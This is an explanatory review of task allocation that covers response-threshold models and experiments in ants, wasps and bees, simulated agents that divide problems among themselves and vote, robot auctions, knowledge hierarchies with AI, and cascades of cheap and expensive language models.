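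The simulation began with five identical workers, each with a threshold of 500 for both of two tasks. Three specialised in one task and spent about 55% of their time on it, while the other two specialised in the second task and spent about 80% of their time on it. Each worker spent about 5% of its time on the task it had not specialised in. Each task therefore received the equivalent of about 1.75 full-time workers, close to the 1.67 needed for work to balance demand. The specialists were no better at their tasks than the other workers, because all workers in the model have the same fixed efficiency.

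Specialisation depends on how fast workers forget. In simulated colonies of 100, Theraulaz and colleagues varied the forgetting rate while holding the sum of the learning and forgetting rates at 11. At forgetting rates between about 0.4 and 2, the colony divided into workers with low thresholds for a task and workers with high ones. Above 2, workers forgot too quickly for any of them to specialise. Below 0.4, all the workers became specialists. The model counts any worker with a low threshold for a task as a specialist in it, so one worker can be a specialist in both tasks.

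Researchers can test the model by removing a colony's specialists and later returning them. Theraulaz and colleagues simulated this in a colony of 100 workers, 50 of them specialists in one task. If the specialists were away for more than about 1,700 time units, the remaining workers began to take over. After more than about 3,700, the replacements tended to keep the job even after the specialists returned, because the replacements' thresholds for the task had fallen and the specialists' had risen. With fixed thresholds, the replacements would step back however long the absence had lasted.

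### Readiness and ability

The threshold formula is closely related to the Rasch model. It can be rewritten as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ln s − ln θ))),

which is a logistic curve with the logarithm of the stimulus in place of ability and the logarithm of the threshold in place of difficulty. But the Rasch model gives the chance that an agent will succeed, and the threshold model gives the chance that it will start. A threshold measures readiness to act, not ability, and this is as true of artificial problem solvers as of ants. A stimulus, in turn, measures urgency. Hungry larvae are urgent, but they may be no harder to feed than larvae that are slightly less hungry.

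A colony that relies on thresholds can therefore give a task to the wrong worker. Suppose the minor in the earlier example is clumsy, so that a minute of its care lowers the need by only 1 unit, while the major still lowers it by 2. The stimulus then settles at about 16, with the minor working 72% of the time and the major 14%. The minor spends more time on brood care than when it was skilled, because its poor work leaves the stimulus high. Together, the two ants spend the equivalent of 86% of one ant's time on the brood. If they swapped thresholds, 53% would be enough.

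So the rule assigns work well only if something else, such as practice, genes or body shape, makes the most able workers the most ready to work. Researchers have tested insects for such a link in several ways.

### A test with 120 ant colonies

In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) tested the fixed-threshold model on the clonal raider ant. This species has no queens, and all the workers reproduce asexually and at the same time, so researchers can assemble colonies of ants whose genes, age and size they know.

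The team set up 120 colonies of 8 or 16 workers, each with as many larvae as workers. Some colonies had one type of ant, and others had two types in equal numbers. The mixed colonies combined either two genetic lines (A and B), ants about one month and three months old, or regular workers and larger ones called intercastes. Webcams photographed each colony about every 400 seconds, and software calculated how widely each ant ranged. Ants that nurse larvae stay near the nest, while foragers and ants that dispose of waste travel further, so range served as an indirect measure of which tasks each ant did.

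If two types of ant differ only in their thresholds, all colonies, whether mixed or not, should have the same average behaviour, because demand fixes the total amount of work. The types should differ more when they live together than when they live apart, because the type with the lower threshold takes work away from the other. As a result, mixed colonies should show a stronger division of labour.

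Only regular workers and intercastes diverged when mixed, as the model predicted. Colonies of line B ranged further on average than colonies of line A, but the two genetic lines behaved more alike when the team mixed them. Colonies of old ants ranged further than colonies of young ones, and mixing ages had no detectable effect on that difference. Mixed colonies did show more division of labour in the experiments on age and size, but half of the comparisons in the genetic experiments showed no significant difference.

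Ulrich and colleagues could reproduce all these patterns once they let the types differ in efficiency as well as in thresholds, and let larvae of different lines create different levels of demand. Efficiency affects how much time workers spend on a task because they have to remove demand as fast as it grows. In one of their simulations, demand for each of two tasks grows by 0.6 units per worker per time step, and a worker of one type removes 4.5 units per time step while a worker of the other type removes 2. In separate colonies, the efficient workers need to give each task 13% of their time and the inefficient ones 30%. If the two types live together and are equally ready to work, both give each task about 18%. The efficient ants work more than they would in a separate colony because they make up for the inefficient ones, which work less.

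When types are mixed, differences in threshold make their behaviour diverge and differences in efficiency make it converge, so the outcome depends on which differences are larger. With line A larvae, mixing changed the behaviour of line A workers more than that of line B workers, and the level of larval demand helped explain why.

The experiment is strong evidence against the simplest threshold model, because it varied one source of difference at a time in many replicate colonies. It is weaker evidence for the expanded model, because the team searched for values of efficiency and threshold that would reproduce the patterns, without measuring how efficiently the ants worked, and a model with more adjustable quantities can fit more results. Ulrich and colleagues acknowledge that the model can only suggest candidate mechanisms.

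### Are specialists more efficient?

Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, measured efficiency directly. She marked 1,142 ants from 11 colonies of *Temnothorax albipennis*, a species whose workers all have the same body shape, and filmed them doing four jobs: carrying brood to a new nest, fetching honey solution, fetching dead fruit flies, and collecting sand grains for a nest wall. She measured an ant's specialisation in a job as the share of its trips spent on that job, and its efficiency as the average time of its first two trips.

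Specialists were no faster than other ants at carrying brood, fetching honey or fetching flies, and they were slower at collecting sand grains. The delay before an ant began a job, which may reflect its response threshold, did not consistently predict how efficiently it worked. Specialists did much of the colony's work, but the fastest workers did not do more than their share. The potential gain from giving faster ants more work was large, since the quickest brood transport took 100 seconds and the slowest 4,363.

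Part of that variation may be luck. An ant's time on its first trip predicted its time on the second for brood transport, but not reliably for the other three jobs, where far fewer ants supplied data. If two trips are a poor measure of an ant's ability, a modest advantage for specialists could go unnoticed. But this doesn't explain why specialists were slower with sand grains, and they showed no advantage in brood transport, where the measure worked best.

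Dornhaus also found that, among ants that did at least two of the four jobs, being fast at one did not predict being fast at another. This is a problem for the premise that agents can be ranked on a single scale of ability.

In *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, Santoro, Hartley and Lester (2019) followed individual common wasps over their whole working lives. They attached radio tags to wasps from three colonies in New Zealand and recorded 63,757 foraging trips by 1,100 of them. Cameras at the nest entrances showed whether a returning wasp carried fluid, wood pulp or flesh. They analysed specialisation in 848 wasps that they had seen with at least nine loads.

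Specialist wasps made fewer trips per foraging day than generalists and had lives about 6% shorter. The link between specialisation and number of trips appeared in two of the three colonies, where it explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between wasps. Santoro and colleagues did not adjust the number of trips for what the wasps were fetching, although some loads take longer to find than others. They did adjust for this when comparing the length of trips, and found that specialists' trips were neither reliably longer nor shorter across the three colonies. These results do not support the idea that specialists are more efficient, but the claim in the paper's title that they are less efficient rests on small effects.

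In *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024) combined a test of efficiency with a removal experiment. They formed two groups of 200 workers from each of six Florida carpenter ant colonies. The nest floor was at 23 °C apart from one strip at 27 °C, the temperature these ants prefer for their brood. Twice a day a robotic system moved the warm strip to the opposite end of the nest, so the ants had to carry the brood across.

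In the groups that kept their carriers, about 7% of the workers made half of the transports. These frequent carriers were no faster than the occasional ones. In the other groups, each day for ten days, the team removed every ant that had carried brood that day. Transport became slower and slower, and by the tenth day all six of these groups had had at least one session in which no ant moved any brood. When the team returned the removed ants, transport resumed at once, and about 92% of that day's carriers had carried before.

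This looks very different from Wilson's experiments, where the majors took over within an hour. McGregor and colleagues had removed an average of 37% of the workers by the time transport stopped. In the groups with no such removals, about 36% of workers carried brood at least once during the experiment. It seems that the removals eventually took all the ants willing to carry brood, and that few or none of the others replaced them.

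A threshold model can accommodate this if the stimulus has an upper limit. Larvae get hungrier until they are fed, so their hunger should eventually prompt even a worker with a high threshold to respond. But the warm strip was 4 °C warmer than the rest of the floor however long the brood waited. If the cue is the temperature difference, workers with high thresholds may never respond to it. McGregor and colleagues suggest instead that a flexible response would bring these ants little benefit, since they live in a stable climate and nurses seldom die inside the nest.

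The clearest cases of specialists being better at their work come from species whose workers differ in body form. McGregor and colleagues describe how *Pheidole dentata* majors leave the nest to attack foreign ants, while minors retreat inside. Majors also win fights significantly more often than minors do. They are both readier to fight and better at it, presumably because natural selection has shaped their bodies and behaviour together. But Dornhaus puts the share of ant genera with workers of different body forms at less than 15%.

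Even there, medium-sized workers can outperform the biggest. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, discusses an experiment by Wilson on leafcutter ants. The ants that cut tough leaves had heads 2.2 mm wide on average. In groups of same-sized ants, those with 3.1 mm heads and those with 1.1 mm heads both cut leaves more slowly for their weight than those with 2.2 mm heads. In an undisturbed colony, the large ants sometimes cut tough leaves, but the small ones never did.

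Practice may help some insects. In one honeybee colony that Gordon cites, bees that had been foraging for 9 to 11 days brought back larger loads than newer foragers. But Gordon considers the evidence on learning mixed. She also argues that biologists should stop using the phrase "division of labour" for insect colonies, because workers change tasks so often. On this view, a colony's strength is that one worker can replace another. This fits Wilson's majors well but not the carpenter ants, whose brood stayed where it was once the carriers had gone.

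Specialisation could still benefit a colony whose specialists are no faster, because a worker that sticks to one job loses no time switching between jobs. Dornhaus traces this idea back to the economist Adam Smith. Timing individual trips would not reveal the time saved. The saving would also not be a reason to give a particular job to a particular worker, because any worker that stayed with the job would save the same time.

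### Why some workers respond first

Threshold models do not explain why one worker has a lower threshold than another. Herman, Walton and Rueppell (2025), in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*, propose that many tasks relieve a stress, such as heat, cold or hunger, and that the workers most harmed by the stress respond first. A bee that tolerates heat badly would start cooling the hive while its nestmates were still comfortable.

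The hypothesis allows for several mechanisms. Damage to the worker's body might trigger the response or lower the threshold. Alternatively, evolution may have linked sensitivity to vulnerability in the solitary ancestors of social insects, so that a vulnerable animal acted before it came to harm. Herman and colleagues also reinterpret the reinforcement model. If doing a task wears a worker down and makes it more vulnerable to the stress that prompts the task, its threshold will fall without any learning.

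Researchers tested the idea on honeybees, which cool their hives by fanning their wings at the entrance. They blew hot air into two hives until bees began to fan, which happened when the temperature inside had risen from 29 °C to 34 °C. They collected 42 of these early fanners and 41 bees that were near the entrance but not fanning. A day later they put each bee in a tube in a water bath at 48 °C and timed how long it survived, without knowing whether it was a fanner. The fanners died significantly sooner than the other bees (P = 0.02).

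Herman and colleagues call the result preliminary. It comes from only two hives, and the team knew the ages of only a small fraction of the bees. If fanners tend to be older than their nestmates, and older bees cope less well with heat, age alone could explain the difference. Fanning might also have weakened the bees, although the team tried to limit this by catching them as soon as they started fanning.

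Other findings are consistent with this, such as that foragers are among the bees least able to survive starvation. Herman and colleagues expect exceptions, such as guards, which need bodies suited to fighting. Bees that remove diseased brood may also be an exception, since handling it could require a high tolerance of infection.

Even if the hypothesis is right about fanning, vulnerable bees may still be good at it. The experiment measured how long bees survived in the heat, not how much air they moved. A bee that starts early because it is sensitive to heat may help the colony by alerting other bees, which join in when they notice fanning. But if bees that tolerate heat badly also tire sooner in a hot hive, the first bees to fan would be among the colony's weaker fanners.

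## A simulation of problem solvers that allocate themselves

In an insect colony, the workers most ready to do a task may be no better at it than their nestmates. The designer of an artificial group can link readiness to ability by making each agent's thresholds depend on its past success. Halmes simulated such a group in the 2013 thesis that supplied the yes/no response function used above. José Hernández-Orallo, who works on measuring machine intelligence, supervised the project, which was about how to test the intelligence of a group of machines. In the simulation, agents divide themselves among several problems, and those on the same problem vote on the answer.

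### How the simulation works

The agents face several yes/no questions at once. In each round, an agent leaves its current problem with probability 0.5, so it stays for two rounds on average. An agent that has left picks a problem, possibly the same one, using the threshold formula from the ant models, S² / (S² + θ²). Every agent then answers its question, and the agents on each problem vote. Finally, the program updates the stimuli and thresholds.

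The stimulus changes by the rule

new S = 0.98 × S + 4 − β × crowd − 4 × accuracy.

"Crowd" is the share of all agents currently working on the problem, and β is normally half the number of problems. "Accuracy" is a weighted average of the group's record on the problem, with about 86% of the weight on the last five rounds. The constant 4 makes every problem more urgent over time. The crowd term makes a problem less attractive when many agents are working on it, and the accuracy term makes it less attractive when the group is solving it well. Halmes added the factor 0.98 to stop the stimulus from growing without limit.

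Without the crowd term, the stimulus drifts towards 200 times the group's recent error rate. It settles at 40 for a problem that the group gets right 80% of the time, and at 80 for one that it gets right 60% of the time. An abandoned problem counts as 0% accurate, so its stimulus climbs towards 200.

Thresholds at first follow the reinforcement rule from the insect models. Each round, an agent's threshold for the problem it is working on falls by 2, and its thresholds for all other problems rise by 0.5. All thresholds stay between 1 and 100.

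### Placing specialists

The first test of the full model had two problems of difficulty 10 and two agents of ability 8, each with triple ability on a different problem. Each agent was therefore correct 80.3% of the time on the problem it specialised in and 57.6% of the time on the other. The agents did not know which problem was which. Over 50 runs of 1,000 rounds, they spent 50% of their time on the problem they specialised in, the same as if they had chosen at random.

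The formula for choosing problems had worked in an earlier test, in which Halmes fixed the thresholds by hand. Agents whose threshold was three times as high for the wrong problem spent about 80% of their time on the right one. The reinforcement rule was at fault because it lowers an agent's threshold for whichever problem the agent is working on. An agent that divides its time equally between two problems becomes readier to work on both, because each threshold falls by an average of 0.75 a round. Good answers lower a problem's stimulus, but all the agents share that stimulus, so its level doesn't distinguish the specialist from the others.

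Halmes then made the thresholds depend on each agent's accuracy, a, on each problem, averaged over roughly its last 100 answers there. The threshold for the agent's current problem falls by 2 × a², and its threshold for any other problem rises by 0.5 / a². For an agent that divides its time equally, the threshold for the right problem falls by about 0.26 a round, and the threshold for the wrong one rises by about 0.42. With this change, the two agents spent 70% of their time on the right problems.

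Part of the remaining 30% arises because the agents have difficulty trading places. If each agent is on the wrong problem and one moves, both are then on the same problem and the other problem scores zero. The empty problem's stimulus rises quickly and soon draws an agent back, usually the one that just left, because that agent still has the lower threshold for it. The agents therefore return to their old places before the second one moves.

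Four agents did better on two problems than two agents did. If agents chose at random, all four would be on the same problem 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two agents. An agent in a group of four can therefore move without leaving a problem empty, and it has time to discover that it does well on the new one. Restoring the crowd term also helped the two agents. When both are on one problem, the term lowers that problem's stimulus and makes both more likely to leave.

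These results depend on scoring an unattended problem as 0%. If the two specialists chose at random, their group accuracy would be about 52%, lower than the 58% they would get by staying on the wrong problems. If the group could guess on an unattended problem, though, putting both agents on the same problem would yield 59%, slightly better than having both on the wrong ones. Much of the allocation rule's benefit in the simulation comes from keeping an agent on every problem.

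Agents using the success-based rule can also adapt to change. Halmes swapped the two agents' specialisms halfway through a run of 2,500 rounds. Before the swap, the agents had first switched back and forth, then settled on their own problems, with occasional brief visits to the other's. After it, these visits were more successful and lasted longer, until the agents had completely exchanged places. Agents with fixed thresholds would have stayed mostly on what had become the wrong problems. However, the visits that make this adaptation possible waste time in a stable environment.

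### More agents on the hard problem

Halmes next tested whether a group should send more of its members to harder problems. Twelve identical agents of ability 5 were given three problems, of difficulty 3, 5 and 6, which a single agent would get right 73.1%, 61.9% and 58.3% of the time. The program used the problems' difficulties to raise the stimulus of the hardest problem and lower that of the easiest. As the adjustment grew stronger, agents moved from the easiest problem to the hardest. Accuracy on the easiest problem fell considerably, while accuracy on the hardest rose only slowly. With the strongest adjustments, the group did better on the hardest problem than on the easiest.

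The thesis shows these results only in charts, but the voting formula gives similar figures for groups that stay put:

| Agents on easy, middle and hard | Easy | Middle | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 82.2% | 67.5% | 62.4% | 70.7% |
| 2, 4, 6 | 73.1% | 67.5% | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| 2, 3, 7 | 73.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| 6, 3, 3 | 87.6% | 67.5% | 62.4% | 72.5% |

When the problems count equally, the best split gives the easy problem the most agents. Moving two agents from the easy problem to the hard one loses 9 points on the easy problem and gains only 3 on the hard one, because an extra pair of votes adds little when each voter is barely more accurate than a coin flip. Extra agents eventually add little on the easy problem too, but for these three difficulties the hard problem should get more agents than the easy one only when the group has at least 33 members.

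Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, found the same pattern in simulated robots that vote on whether a floor has more black or white tiles. The task is harder when the split is closer. A single robot was right 54% of the time when 51% of the tiles were the majority colour, and 81% of the time when 55% were. The team multiplied the accuracies on all the floors because one wrong answer ruins the mission in their scenario. Their algorithm starts with one robot on each floor and keeps adding pairs of robots wherever they raise accuracy by the largest proportion.

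When a single robot is right 54%, 75% and 81% of the time on three different floors, this method divides 15 robots into groups of 3, 7 and 5, and 29 robots into groups of 11, 11 and 7. With 150 robots, the hardest floor gets well over 100. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues concluded that the hardest task should get the most robots only in large swarms, though they had expected this to be true in swarms of any size. When they simulated robots that take up space and have to avoid each other, accuracy began to fall once a floor had more than about 10 to 15 robots. A large group may therefore be unable to use the extra robots that a hard problem seems to need.

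Halmes also tried to make the agents work out for themselves which problems were hard. To make the result easy to check, Halmes changed the target to equal accuracy on all three problems. Three attempts measured difficulty by the group's recent accuracy on each problem, and all gave mediocre results. Recent accuracy fluctuates, and it depends on who is working on the problem as well as on how hard it is. If the group ever achieved equal accuracy, all three problems would look equally hard. The crowd term would then pull agents away from the hard problem, and accuracy would become unequal again.

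The fourth attempt measured difficulty by each agent's own accuracy on each problem, averaged across agents. An agent's own accuracy doesn't rise just because more agents join the problem, so it remains a good guide to difficulty after agents move. With this measure, the group achieved nearly equal accuracy on all three problems, without the loss of overall accuracy seen in the earlier attempts, which had left problems with no agents more often.

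Averaging the records was simple here because all the agents were equally able. Halmes notes that in a mixed group, the right kind of average depends on the case. If only one agent can solve a problem, the group should treat it as hard, and a measure close to the worst agent's record would show this. If one agent is exceptionally good at a problem that everyone else finds ordinary, the best agent's record is the better guide. A split that equalises accuracy also may not give the highest accuracy. In the table, the split of 2, 3 and 7 comes close to equal accuracy but scores 3 points less than the best split.

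### When weak voters do harm

To study voting separately, Halmes put seven agents with abilities from 1 to 7 on one question of difficulty 5. The weakest was right 50.0% of the time and the strongest 69.3%. A simple majority was right 68.1% of the time, slightly less often than the strongest agent. Weighting votes by the log-odds of each agent's true accuracy raised this to 73.1%. Weights based on each agent's past answers gave 72.8%, so having to learn who was reliable barely reduced the group's accuracy.

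The ideal weights are about 0.82 for the strongest agent, 0.66 and 0.49 for the next two, and nearly zero for the two weakest. Most of the benefit comes from ignoring the weak agents. By the voting formula, a simple majority vote among the three strongest agents would be right 72.8% of the time, and adding the fourth and fifth strongest would lower this to 71.2%.

Weak voters can lower a group's accuracy even when there are many of them. In another experiment, one agent that was right 76.9% of the time voted with a growing number of agents that were right 51.8% of the time. Under majority voting, accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. According to the formula, accuracy is lowest, at about 60.5%, with 13 weak voters. Beyond that, the weak voters' combined judgement improves faster than the strong agent's influence shrinks. Weights proportional to ability reduced the loss of accuracy,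 and log-odds weights prevented it.

An odd number of weak voters is especially harmful under majority voting because it makes ties possible. Two weak voters often vote in opposite ways, which leaves the decision to the strong agent.

Halmes repeated the experiment with weak voters that were right 57.6% of the time, and concluded that they help under every voting system. Under majority voting, accuracy does rise as more of them join, but two weak voters and the strong agent are right only 71% of the time, and the group needs 16 weak voters to do better than the strong agent alone. A group that can't weight its votes may do best to leave a question to its strongest member.

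### Imitation

All these results assume that agents answer independently. Halmes next let them answer in turn and copy each other. The imitation rate is the probability that an agent repeats a randomly chosen earlier answer instead of working out its own.

When the seven agents of abilities 1 to 7 answered in random order, majority accuracy fell as the imitation rate rose. With complete imitation, everyone repeated the first answer, so the group was only as accurate as a randomly chosen member (58.4%). When the agents answered in order of ability, with the strongest first, imitation raised accuracy slightly, from 68.1% without imitation to 69.3% with complete imitation, which was the strongest agent's own accuracy.

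Imitating the best member helped only because the group had been doing worse than that member. Halmes then replaced the three weakest agents with agents of ability 4, and imitation hurt the group even when the strongest agent answered first. By the voting formula, a majority vote of this group's independent answers is right about 73% of the time, so complete imitation lowers its accuracy by 4 percentage points. Weighting is a better way to give able members more influence, since it keeps the useful information in everyone else's answers.

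Imitation can be more valuable when one agent knows something that the others can't find out. *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (Chmait, Dowe and colleagues, 2016) used a test derived from work by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. Agents move around a grid with a "good" object and an "evil" one, and earn or lose points by being on or next to them. Each agent sees only its own cell and the eight around it. In one condition, ten simple agents shared the grid with an expert that knew where the good object would go next, and they followed the expert whenever they could see it.

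| Average score per agent | Small grid | Large grid |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Following the expert | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Following the winner of an auction | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Pooling what everyone sees | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The small grid had about 100 cells and the large one about 900. In the auction, the agent that saw the highest reward nearby chose where the whole group went. Following the expert was by far the best method on the small grid, but on the large one it was much worse than pooling, probably because few agents came close enough to see the expert. On a grid of about 400 cells, following the expert overtook the auction after about 300 steps.

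Chmait and colleagues scored a group by its members' average reward, so they did not need independent votes. Their results show that a group can fail to benefit from a very able member, but not which problem that member should take, because all the agents had the same task.

### Matching ability to difficulty

The thesis doesn't settle that question either. The 12 agents in the difficulty experiment were equally able, so it tested whether hard problems should get more agents, without testing whether they should get the strongest ones. Halmes left the matching of ability to difficulty for future work. The "preferred zone" idea described earlier would add a distance to the threshold formula:

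P = S² / (S² + μθ² + νd²), with d = |α − λ|.

The weights μ and ν set how much the threshold and the distance d matter. Working on one problem would also make an agent readier for others of similar difficulty. As calculated earlier, the rule sometimes produces a worse match than its reverse. It also requires the group to know every ability and difficulty on a common scale, although Halmes concluded that difficulty is specific to each agent.

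The success-based thresholds might produce some of this matching without a common scale. If an agent divides its time equally between two problems, its threshold for a problem falls when its accuracy on that problem is above about 71% and rises when it is below. With agents of ability 10 and 5 and questions of difficulty 3 and 6, the stronger agent would become ready for both questions, while the weaker one would become ready for the easy question and reluctant to take the hard one, which favours sorted assignment. With difficulties of 6 and 12, the stronger agent would become ready only for the easier question and the weaker agent for neither, which favours reversed assignment.

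In both cases the thresholds favour the assignment that gives more correct answers. This agreement is partly luck, because the 71% cut-off comes from the learning and forgetting rates, which Halmes adapted from the insect models. A simulation would have to show whether the agents really settle this way.

Such a simulation should also make communication take effort. In the thesis, agents can see every problem's stimulus, and the program combines their records without any effort on their part. Weak solvers are also as good as strong ones at choosing problems. Halmes suggests changing this by adding random errors to agents' choices, with larger errors for less able agents.

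### Thresholds and auctions in robots

Engineers have compared thresholds with auctions, in which agents bid for tasks and the best bid wins. Kalra and Martinoli, in *A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation* (2006), simulated 10, 20 or 40 robots in an arena 100 units wide. There were always 20 events to deal with, because a new one appeared whenever a robot finished one. The robots were equally able, so the best robot for an event was usually the closest.

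In the threshold version, the stimulus was one divided by the robot's distance from the event, and each robot went to the nearest event within a set distance. Always responding to a stimulus above the threshold worked better than responding with some probability, which is how the insects in the models respond. In the auction version, the robots bid their distances, and the closest robot and event were matched first.

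When the robots had exact positions for themselves and the events, the auctions dealt with more events and needed less travel than the threshold method. An auction compares the robots before one is sent, whereas a robot following a threshold uses only its own distance from an event, so two robots may set off for the same one. However, the auctions needed more computing time and a number of messages proportional to the number of robots times the number of events, while the threshold method needed no messages.

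Once the typical error in a robot's estimate of its position exceeded about 8 units, the auctions lost their advantage in the number of events handled, although they still saved travel when there were at least as many robots as events. Short-range communication was enough for the auctions because the robots competing for an event were usually close together. Groups of 40 robots did best with a range of 10 to 15 units. Kalra and Martinoli caution that this may not hold where competitors are far apart, as they could easily be in an office or a computer network.

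Auctions aren't always the best method, even with good information. Halmes describes a comparison by Campos and colleagues of methods for assigning trucks to paint booths, where changing colour means flushing out the old paint. In the auction, booths bid more for urgent trucks, for quick jobs and for trucks that matched the last colour in their queue. An algorithm based on ant thresholds did better than the auction. Specialising helps here even if every booth paints equally well, because a booth that keeps to one colour avoids flushing.

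*Wasp-based Agents for Distributed Factory Coordination* applies a threshold model to the same kind of paint shop and notes that its machines in effect learn when to bid for a job and when not to. The two approaches can therefore overlap, and *Effect of load on agent based algorithms for distributed task allocation* reports that a hybrid of them was more efficient and robust.

Recent work tries to reduce what each method requires. In *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation* (2026), agents join an activity once a fixed share of their neighbours has done so, without learning or exchanging bids. The swarm kept its intended distribution across a 33-fold range of densities, but its fixed settings did not give the largest possible harvest.

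*Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026) also uses an auction, but the robots send no messages. Each robot estimates where the others are, calculates every robot's bids and applies the same fixed rule to choose its own task. To avoid constant switching, each robot changes task at most once every 20 time steps, moving to the task chosen in the majority of its recent calculations. Two robots can still choose the same task if their estimates differ, so this method also depends on good information about the rest of the group.

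## Passing problems up and routing them in advance

A group can match solvers to difficulty only if it knows how difficult its problems are, and a workshop doesn't know this about most machines when they arrive. In *escalation*, a weaker or cheaper solver tries first and passes on what it can't solve, so the group spends effort on failed attempts. In *routing*, somebody predicts how hard the problem is, or how likely each solver is to succeed, and picks the solver before any attempt, so the choice depends on the prediction.

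### Knowledge hierarchies

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) gives the standard economic model of escalation when matching problems with the people who can solve them is costly. In the model, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists who have learned to solve the exceptional or harder ones.

The best division of knowledge depends on how much time learning and communication take. Suppose ten technicians each see 100 machines a month, of which 80 have common faults and 20 have rare ones. Keeping up with the common faults takes a technician 10 hours a month, and keeping up with the rare ones takes another 20. If everybody learns everything, the workshop spends 300 hours a month on learning. If the technicians learn only the common faults and one expert learns only the rare ones, learning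 takes 120 hours, but the expert receives 200 machines a month. If each handover takes half an hour of the expert's time, the total is 220 hours and the hierarchy saves time. If it takes an hour, the total is 320 hours, which is more than if everybody learned everything.

Faster learning can also make the expert unnecessary. If a good manual cut the time needed to learn the rare faults from 20 hours to 8, teaching everybody would take 180 hours, compared with 208 for the hierarchy. Easier communication makes the expert more useful, because one expert can then help more technicians, who have less reason to learn the rare faults themselves.

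In Garicano's model, experts differ from workers in what they have learned, not necessarily in natural talent. A rare fault may not be hard for someone who has seen it before. The model therefore gives a reason to send unusual problems to a specialist, even one who is no better than anyone else at the usual ones.

Real firms show some of this pattern. Alfred Sloan, who once headed General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached the top of the company: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In their survey *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that early empirical studies have confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

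### AI as worker or expert

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a later version of the model, in which people differ in knowledge and solve any problem whose difficulty is below their own level. An expert therefore has an advantage over a worker only on problems that the expert can solve and the worker can't. Escalation works well under these assumptions because workers keep the problems they can solve and pass up the rest, all of which the expert can solve except those that are too hard for the expert as well.

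In the model, firms turn computing power into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Computing power is plentiful and people's time is scarce. The effect depends on where the AI would have stood in the old hierarchy:

| | What changes | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a worker's knowledge | The best experts move to supporting AI workers, and some human workers become experts | The most knowledgeable people; the least knowledgeable lose |
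| AI with an expert's knowledge | The least knowledgeable people get help from AI, and some human experts return to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable |
| AI that may only advise | AI helps human workers but does no production work itself | The least knowledgeable |

The loss in the first row comes from competition for routine work and from worse help. Suppose problems are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 100, and a worker with knowledge of 40 can turn to an expert with knowledge of 90. Together they solve 90% of the worker's problems. If that expert leaves to supervise AI agents and one with knowledge of 70 takes over, the worker and the new expert solve only 70%.

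A regulator that lets AI give advice but not work on its own reduces inequality, but also lowers total output. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the difference between AI that only advises and AI that works on its own could explain why some studies find that AI helps the least skilled most, while others find that it helps the highly skilled and replaces the rest. Most of their evidence that firms have reorganised in these ways is anecdotal, for example that junior investment bankers have less contact with senior partners.

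The results also assume a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and gives each agent two kinds of knowledge, and a problem may require both. Suppose a repair needs 60 units of mechanical knowledge and 70 of electronic knowledge. A technician with 80 and 40 and an AI system with 50 and 90 can't do it alone, but they can do it together. Neither ranks above the other overall, so passing the repair "up" has no clear meaning.

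### Cascades of language models

Developers of language models use the same structure and call it a cascade. A cheap model answers first, and a more expensive one takes over if the answer doesn't seem good enough. FrugalGPT (2023) was an early example.

Suppose there are 100 problems. The weak solver costs $1 per attempt and solves 70 of them. The strong solver costs $10 per attempt and solves those 70 and 20 more. If a free and perfect check identifies the wrong answers, the weak solver attempts all 100 problems for $100, and the strong solver attempts the remaining 30 for $300.

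Now suppose that the check passes a fifth of wrong answers and rejects a tenth of right ones. It lets through 6 of the 30 wrong answers, and the strong solver would have solved 4 of those 6 problems on average. It rejects the other 24 wrong answers and 7 right ones, so the strong solver gets 31 problems and has to redo 7 that were already solved.

| | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver alone | 70 | 100 |
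| Strong solver alone | 90 | 1,000 |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 90 | 400 |
| Cascade with the imperfect check | 86 | 410 |
| Random choice of solver, at the same cost | 77 | 410 |

The last row shows how much the check contributes. A group that spent 410 by sending about a third of the problems, chosen at random, to the strong solver and the rest to the weak one would solve 77.

A cascade costs less than the strong solver alone if the weak solver's cost, as a fraction of the strong solver's, is smaller than the share of problems it keeps. In the example, these figures are 10% and 69%. If Carla takes as long over a repair as Ana, letting Carla try first uses more hours in total, although it may still free some of Ana's time.

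In a workshop the check is often easy, because the machine either runs or it doesn't. But a language model's wrong answer can look just like a right one, so most cascades rely on a confidence score and escalate the question if the score is below a threshold. This threshold is for the quality of an answer, unlike an ant's response threshold, which is for its readiness to start work. Raising the confidence threshold moves accuracy towards the strong model's, but if it is set too high, the cascade escalates every question, which would cost 1,100 in the example.

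*Intern-Decision* (2026) reports a small cascade of this kind on 111 hard test items. The small model alone got 82 right and a larger model got 99. The cascade sent 42 items to the larger model and got 97 of the 111 right, in an estimated 47% of the time the larger model needed for all of them. Escalating 42 items at random would have given about 88 correct answers, so the confidence score was informative. The result comes from only one threshold on one small test, and the paper doesn't present it as the best policy.

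*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used cascades to score students' work. It tested thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and chose the cheapest efficient one whose kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, stayed within 0.02 of the large model's. With Claude models, the cascade cost 76% less than always using the large model and cut median waiting time by 61%. Its kappa was 0.017 lower. This difference was not statistically significant, but the data were consistent with a loss of up to 0.039.

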